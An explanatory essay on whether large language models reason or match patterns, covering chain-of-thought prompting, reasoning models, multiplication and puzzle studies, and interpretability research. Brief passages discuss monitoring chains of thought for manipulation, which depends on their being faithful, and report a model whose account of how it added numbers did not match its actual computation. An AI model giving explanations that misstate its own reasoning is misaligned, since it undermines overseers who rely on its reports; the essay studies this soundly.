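# The missing understanding of how large language models reason

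## The open problem and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. A model learns how to answer questions from enormous quantities of text, not from a procedure written by programmers, and its developers cannot simply inspect the trained model to see what procedure it learned. When a model gets a hard question right, it may have worked through steps that lead to the answer, or it may have produced something that resembles answers in its training text, and researchers often cannot tell which. In May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Two months later, in interviews for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning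 Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers still disagreed about what such models are doing.

### How a model produces text

Most of today's language models are transformers, the standard network design for language models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, whose workings *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes. In each layer, an operation called "attention" moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. Another operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability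 for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. Each new token takes a complete pass, and each pass depends on the tokens produced by earlier passes, as *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) notes. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a pass contains a fixed number of sequential operations, however hard the question is. A model that must answer in the next token gets the same number of steps for 3 + 4 as for a problem that would take a mathematician an afternoon. If it writes intermediate text first, it gets another pass for every token, and later passes can use that text as input.

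The network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model receives real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. If the text consists of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁ … xₖ). Each term is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The sum covers every position in the text (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025), so a single page provides hundreds of training examples.

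Large language models are trained on text from encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The text therefore includes a great many proofs and worked solutions. Training a model to predict the next line of a proof rewards it both for following the argument and for having seen a similar proof, which causes much of the later difficulty in understanding how models reason.

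Post-training then refines the pretrained model. Developers can train it to imitate good examples, or they can use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences. For mathematics and code, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is typically rewarded when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. This check does not assess how the model reached the answer.

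### From prompting to reasoning models

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and its answer, and reads back as it continues. An earlier version of the idea was the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations, used mainly for tasks about programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues popularized the idea in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They changed only the prompt. In one of their questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example question with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

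The largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, when the prompt included eight worked examples. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but that fully explaining the computation behind the answer remained an open question.

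In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought without being prompted for one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with the earlier GPT-4o on the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. (Researchers call the one-attempt figure pass@1. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.) o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek built similar systems. The term "reasoning model" has come to mean a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long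 chain of thought before it answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning training immediately answers "sugar cube" and then finds a justification for each line. A reasoning system goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settles on the coffee bean. But just before the answer, its chain of thought includes the odd claim that the pencil and the candle fit well *because* being up high and being drowned are not essential to them, when that is a reason to reject them.

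A correct answer can follow a muddled explanation. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A written step is called load-bearing if changing it changes the answer, whether or not the step is faithful. From the start, OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and said that this assumed the chain was faithful and legible. It also decided to show users only a summary. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy, so outside researchers cannot inspect the raw chains of some of the strongest models.

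### The fourth challenge

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the problem. The survey lists 18 obstacles to making language models safe, and the fourth is that researchers lack a qualitative understanding of how the models reason. The published version came out in September 2024, the same month as OpenAI's o1, so its evidence comes from the period when researchers relied mainly on prompting to get models to reason.

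Anwar and colleagues define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions from prior knowledge", which is broad enough to include much plain recall. The dispute is about a narrower ability, that of drawing conclusions through linked steps that would also work on unfamiliar cases. The rival account is pattern matching, in which the model bases its answer on the problem's resemblance to training examples, without carrying out the steps that would derive it. The two accounts predict different results on problems that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training examples in a way that matters, such as being longer, deeper or newly combined.

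The survey found that models showed some ability to reason about such problems and that larger models did better, but even the largest struggled with many kinds of problem. The survey's central question is whether these limits are fundamental or whether greater scale and better training will remove them. It divides this question into five sub-problems.

The first question is whether the limits on models' reasoning will disappear as models grow. The survey treats the better scores of larger models as circumstantial evidence, because test problems may have leaked into the training text and developers give mathematics special attention in training. A scaling law for reasoning in general would help. It would be a measured curve relating a model's size to the difficulty of the problems it can solve. The limits are temporary if the curve keeps climbing, but if it flattens while models continue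 to grow, something in their design is holding them back.

Researchers who study internal mechanisms address the question more directly. They look for circuits, which are sets of connected components inside the network. They link a circuit to a behaviour by intervening on its components and observing how the behaviour changes. The survey cites Hou and colleagues, who found traces of the correct tree of inferences in the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Their tasks were simple and artificial, so nobody knew whether the finding would hold for harder or less familiar ones.

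Most of the early studies tested deduction, and the survey asks for more work on other kinds of reasoning:

- **Deductive** reasoning reaches a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. All mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, so whales breathe air.
- **Inductive** reasoning goes from instances to a rule. Someone who sees 3, 6, 12, 24 concludes that each number is double the last.
- **Abductive** reasoning picks the explanation that best fits an observation. The street is wet, so it probably rained.
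- **Causal** reasoning works out what an event brings about, or what brought it about. In an example from Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, soup sits on a table while someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets colder.

Scholars disagree about which of these should be hard for a language model. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think induction and abduction are easy for a system that learns from examples. They report Felin and Holweg's argument that such a system can never be a complete reasoner, because it lacks experience of the world and so has no causal expectations. Kempt and Lavie suspect Felin and Holweg underrate models that can correct their own mistakes.

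Another sub-problem is where the ability to reason comes from. Studies had credited training on worked solutions, computer code and instruction following, but had not separated their contributions. It was also unclear whether a model that improves after training on worked solutions reasons better or has learned better rules of thumb.

Transformers also have computational limits. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer cannot in general decide in a single forward pass whether a path connects two points in a network. Generating intermediate steps extends what it can compute. But even if a transformer could carry out a procedure in principle, it may never learn that procedure from examples.

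The survey turns these sub-problems into seven research questions. In shortened form, with their original numbers, they are:

41. Does general reasoning ability reliably improve with scale, and can a scaling law predict the improvement?
42. Can studies of a model's internals explain the mechanisms behind different types of reasoning, including the cases where it fails?
43. How well do models reason non-deductively? Can they infer rules from observations, and do they build a coherent model of the world from scattered information?
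44. How do models acquire reasoning from their training, and which examples matter most?
45. Does training on written reasoning improve reasoning robustly, including out of distribution?
46. What are the computational limits of transformers that may write intermediate steps, and does some symbolic programming language match their power exactly?
47. Which algorithms can transformers learn, and how does that relate to whether a program in RASP, a language for describing transformer computations, can express them?

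### Why it bears on safety

Anwar and colleagues give two reasons for treating this as a safety problem. A model that cannot reason robustly may behave in undesirable and even unsafe ways in situations unlike its training. And if a model is misaligned, meaning it is not trying to behave as its developer intends, robust reasoning lets it do the wrong thing competently.

Evidence that models only match patterns should worry a hospital that relies on one for unusual cases, but slightly reassure anyone who fears that a model might plan against its operators. Evidence that models reason well should have the opposite effect on both. A developer who misjudges which is true will guard against the wrong kind of failure.

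### Why a test score cannot decide it

Suppose a multiple-choice test asks for 47 × 38. A model may have memorized the product from its training text. It may instead use a shortcut, picking the only option that is a little under 2,000 and ends in 6, as 7 × 8 does. Or it may derive the answer by multiplying the parts and adding the results. All three methods give 1,786 and earn the same mark, but only the last would also work for two ten-digit numbers with no options to choose from.

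Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which a model had reached the right answer, and found two that had got there by coincidence. They also read 50 that ended in a wrong answer, and 46% of those were almost correct, with a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. Scoring only the final answers counts the lucky ones as successes and the nearly sound arguments as failures. GSM8K was a hard test in 2022, and by September 2024 OpenAI considered it useless for telling the best models apart. The higher scores alone also do not show whether memory, shortcuts or derivation had improved.

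Researchers therefore alter the problems so that memory and shortcuts stop working. Compositional tasks work well for this because the model must combine the results of simpler operations in the right order, and an experimenter can add operations at will. Other researchers intervene inside the network, or edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

People who have looked at this evidence disagree about how to interpret it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in the same article that the model that solved the unit distance problem "is reasoning like a human would". Studdiford and Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, think the contrast between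 pattern matching and reasoning is mistaken, because people also match patterns when they reason about everyday events.

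## The case that language models match patterns

The first detailed case for pattern matching came from arithmetic that children learn to do on paper. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and it got 59% right. The models they tested are long obsolete, but much of the later argument is a response to their study.

Dziri and colleagues describe a problem by its computation graph, a diagram of every value a procedure produces on the way to the answer, with arrows from each value to the values computed from it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, or the number of steps that must be done in sequence.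 Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider without adding any new kind of step.

The study used three compositional tasks. One was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. Another was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house and what pet they own. In the third, the model had to choose numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing any two that were next to each other in the list. (From 3, 5, 4 the right choice is 3 and 4, although 5 is the largest number.) On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

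Dziri and colleagues tested whether the models had just had too little training on the task. They fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained it further on a single task, using about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same collapse occurred when the training examples included written working as well as answers. They also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, because small networks sometimes start to generalize late. This cost $50,000 for the version without working and did not help.

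In some partly correct answers, GPT-3 got the first and last digits of a product right without working out the middle ones, because it had picked up two regularities. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends largely on their first digits.

Dziri and colleagues then looked for signs of pattern matching in the models' working by checking, for each value, how often the whole calculation leading to it had appeared in the training data. Those calculations had appeared more often when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if the models were matching patterns, but the evidence is correlational. A model that had learned the procedure, but performed rare steps less reliably than common ones, would show the same correlation. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internals, so they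 could not tell which explanation was right.

Dziri and colleagues also tested the models on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size they had left out of training. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% followed working with at least one mistake, so the models cannot have derived those answers from the steps they wrote. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized many products during pretraining, where finished products would have appeared more often than the working behind them.

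### How errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that long problems will defeat these models. Suppose a procedure applies the same operation over and over, each time to the previous result. Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong when it starts from a correct value. Let c be the highest probability that a step starting from a wrong value gets back to the correct one. If sₙ is the probability of being correct after n steps, then

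sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers runs that were right and stay right, and the second covers runs that were wrong and recover. As n grows, the upper bound on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, accuracy is at most about 39% after 100 steps and about 9% in the long run. With the same ε and c = 0.5, the long-run bound is about 98%.

The argument depends on models not correcting themselves. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε because they only consider recovery by chance, where a step happens to turn a wrong input into the right output. That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes each line once, but much less so for one that checks its work and goes back when it finds a contradiction.

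Sinha and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, even if it never recovers from an error. If errors are independent and occur on average once in 100 steps, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. At one error in 1,000 steps, that rises to 693 steps, and at one in 10,000, to about 6,900. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change scores on a test of short problems, but it would let the model finish tasks ten times as long with the same odds.

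Errors do compound, but they do not set a permanent limit on how long a calculation models can complete. They are also weak evidence of pattern matching, because even a clerk who understands multiplication perfectly will make a mistake in a long enough calculation.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the intermediate steps. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. It learned the digits at both ends of the product but not the four in between. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

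The middle digits of a product are hard because they depend on so much of the input. The units digit depends on only one pair of digits, while the thousands digit depends on four pairs, plus a carry that depends on all the columns before it.

Bai and colleagues got a network of the same small size to 100% by changing its training. They began with examples that included written working, then removed a few tokens of it at each stage until only the question and answer remained. They found that the network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved those needed for each digit of the answer. Another network reached 99% without training on written working, because an additional training objective made it predict the running sum used to calculate each digit.

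These results weaken the claim that transformers are inherently unable to multiply. The architecture could do it, but ordinary training got stuck at a partial solution. The results support a narrower version of the argument in *Faith and Fate*, that training on questions and answers alone can teach a network shortcuts even when it could learn a general method.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to writing numbers as a single line of digits. If the digit products are arranged on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

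Bai and colleagues note that some recent proprietary models can multiply long numbers, but may be using tools such as a calculator. A correct answer from a commercial chatbot therefore does not show that the network did the multiplication itself.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple extended the case to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger, and used simulators to check every move. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought.

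| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Began at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping forward | About 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unprotected | Mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
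| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Varied; about 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest.

Two other findings were harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. In the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

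Performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. That explanation would fit pattern matching. But River Crossing also requires a search, while a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

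The best-known reply was partly a joke. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen never intended it as a serious rebuttal, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as full of errors. But one of its objections was correct. Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles, but replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

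Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of room. A solution to the Tower of Hanoi doubles in length with each disk, and at about ten tokens per move, it reaches a limit of 64,000 tokens at 12 or 13 disks. In the corrected version of the reply, Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that, but suggests that they chose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small.

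Shojaee and colleagues answer that the mistakes came too early for this to explain them. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error typically came at around move 40. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they turned off random sampling, so that it always chose the most probable token. Standard programs for solving these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory.

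Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, raise the problem of compounding errors again. Even a model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of completing the 13-disk puzzle. This is a fair warning about very long solutions, but the same model would complete the eight-disk puzzle about 97% of the time. A model that makes a mistake once every 40 moves would complete it about 0.2% of the time, which is much closer to what Apple found. Compounding errors can therefore explain the collapse only if these models broke a simple rule every few dozen moves.

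Khan and colleagues also let models write and run code. When o4-mini couldn't do this, it sometimes answered that solvable River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Once it could run code, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, after its own test exposed a mistake in its first plan. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a faulty plan and did not catch the error. Khan and colleagues conclude that the failure Apple found was in execution, not reasoning.

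Shojaee and colleagues reject this and compare it to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where a right answer would not show that the student could integrate. But finding and repairing a flaw in a plan is surely part of reasoning, so the o4-mini result counts against the broadest reading of Apple's title. It is a single case, however, and does not explain why models without tools failed to follow an algorithm they were given.

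All of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onward are free of it. He gave no data, but said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) returned to the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, but no rerun of Apple's tests on the leading models of 2026 appears to have been published. Bubeck may well be right, given how much models have improved, but a higher score alone would not show whether they had learned to follow the algorithm.

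### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati tries to explain both the failures and the successes. Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models often work, and told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but argues that they rely on approximate retrieval, just as earlier language models did.

Retrieval here means drawing on numerical representations learned in training, which place related pieces of text close together, rather than looking up a stored answer. The model can combine parts of many examples into something new. The chain of thought helps by adding text to the context that makes a good continuation more likely. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the words matter less than what they bring to mind.

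The account also explains why models have improved so much at mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reinforce steps that a model has pieced together in these fields whenever they lead to a correct result. The model learns from more and more examples of successful steps, without necessarily learning the general procedure behind them. Kambhampati thinks that Apple's puzzles showed how long a chain of steps models can handle this way, and that newer models have extended that limit unevenly.

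Kambhampati calls this a hypothesis, and it is difficult to test. If it is right, a model's failures should depend more on its training data than on how hard a problem is, but companies do not publish the training data of their strongest models. The hypothesis must also be broadened to explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. If retrieval can combine familiar pieces into a long, correct and original argument, it differs from reasoning much less than its name suggests.

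### Comparisons with people

If models match patterns and people reason, they should make different mistakes. Two studies from 2026 compared models and people directly and reached quite different conclusions.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the 60 questions ten times. They also gave 100 adults three original and three altered riddles each.

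The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

Fascendini and colleagues strengthened this result by testing whether the models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The models reproduced some riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence than the frequency counts in *Faith and Fate*, because ordinary practice at solving riddles would not obviously make the altered version, which was easier, harder to solve.

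But none of the models used its thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore measures quick answers, and a model with time to reread the question might detect that the trick was gone. The results also varied by model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro answering most of the altered riddles literally and each of the others answering as if there were a trick more than a third of the time.

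Studdiford and Lupyan found that people make many of the same mistakes as models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions of everyday events and asked them to choose between two ways of filling a blank. People averaged 71% correct. Gemma-4-12b, the model that most resembled them, averaged 61%, and the kinds of question that were hard for people were mostly hard for it too (a correlation of 0.89).

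Small changes in wording greatly affected people's answers. When a question described coffee on the table and someone turning on the stove, 79% correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When the question was changed to describe stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when it came back later, which suggests the errors were not just lapses of attention.

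Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not affect the answer, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of someone. Others responded to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the first group reduced the models' resemblance to people far more than switching off the second. The models' humanlike answers therefore depended on pattern matching, but that hardly shows that they were failing to do something people do, because by the same standard the people who expected the stew to get warmer were not reasoning either.

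The comparison is less informative about stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that such models match patterns better rather than represent the world more abstractly, but they could not examine the mechanisms.

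## The case that language models reason

A model could complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also remember that a similar sentence in its training data ended in "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found both processes.

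### Steps inside the network

A network's units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. Its 30 million units, called features, often each stand for a single recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which, and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes the imitation and might not match the original model, they tested it by changing the original model's activity.

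On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized sentence about Dallas cannot explain that answer, because the second step also worked with a different state. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was operating alongside the two steps.

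Another prompt called for abductive reasoning. It described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and the task was to name another symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. When researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis the model had represented, a gallbladder problem.

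The model's method of addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

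The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in places that look nothing like a sum. In one citation, the journal's volume number ended in 6, and the year before the journal was founded ended in 9. The model could predict the year of publication by adding the two numbers. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model was using the rule about 6 and 9 as one step in a calculation, much as people use their times tables, even if a skeptic could fairly call the rule itself a memorized pattern.

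These examples show that a model can carry out linked steps in a single forward pass, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The imitation also leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and it copies the attention patterns without explaining what produced them. The chains are also short, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier circuit studies mostly used simple tasks in which the model answers without writing out steps.

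In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use different components to remember facts and to reason. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 30 questions of each type. Disabling the components most active in recall lowered recall accuracy by 15%, and disabling those most active in reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14%. Each change barely affected accuracy on the other type of question. Disabling the same number of random components had little effect on either type.

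This suggests that the two abilities are partly separate, but the evidence is thin. With 30 questions of each type, the drops amount to four or five questions at most. One of the reasoning questions asked which continent Paris is in, given that it is the capital of France and France is in Europe. A model could answer that from memory. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that reasoning happens mainly in later layers, but two of the three layers that consistently specialized in it were among the earliest. Their abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiments they describe used only one model.

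### How far the tools reach

Researchers can now study larger models, though usually in less detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once, and they often correspond to concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. The method misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

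Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as compact as those made of learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis.

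Understanding most neurons would still not explain how they combine to solve a hard problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that circuit graphs take a lot of manual labelling. *ADAG* (2026) automates this work with a language model because larger models would otherwise be impractical to study. The two best-known teams in the field have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes a similar change by Anthropic's team partly to the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models.

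Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So the best models probably do more internal reasoning than the one in the Dallas experiment, but nobody has traced it in as much detail.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The argument from training begins with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model (one that has only gone through pretraining) on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions to imitate.

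For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and software rewards those that are correct and in the required format. Training scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, even if a wrong answer contained several good steps.

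During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to go back and check earlier steps, though this training included no examples of doing so. This weakens the argument in *Faith and Fate* that errors must accumulate, because that argument assumed that models rarely recover from a mistake.

Reinforcement learning could be teaching models to reason in new ways, or it could be making them more likely to use methods they already had. Researchers try to tell these apart by comparing pass@k scores at small and large values of k. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, then

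pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose that a trained model always solves 60% of the problems on a test and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the test and the base model is expected to solve 2%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 60%, but the base model is expected to solve about 87% at least once.

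Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them in many cases when k was large. On this evidence, training made good solutions more common but added none that the base model could not have produced, and it made some of the rarer ones disappear.

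Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, however. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck does not explain all the correct answers. But pass@k is also of little use for judging long arguments. If a solution needs 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, the model would need more than a billion attempts on average to write one correct solution. Training that makes such a solution likely on the first attempt gives the model an ability it lacked in practice, even if it could already do each step.

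Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out mathematically when this training should teach a model to combine skills correctly. In their simplified model, a language model already has a fixed set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. It is told only whether the final answer is right. What matters is the ratio

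ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses the skill at this step) / P(correct answer | it does not).

Training makes the model more likely to use the skill at that step if ρ is above 1, and less likely if ρ is below 1. When the right skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, the model learns the correct sequence in a number of training rounds that grows with the square of the sequence's length.

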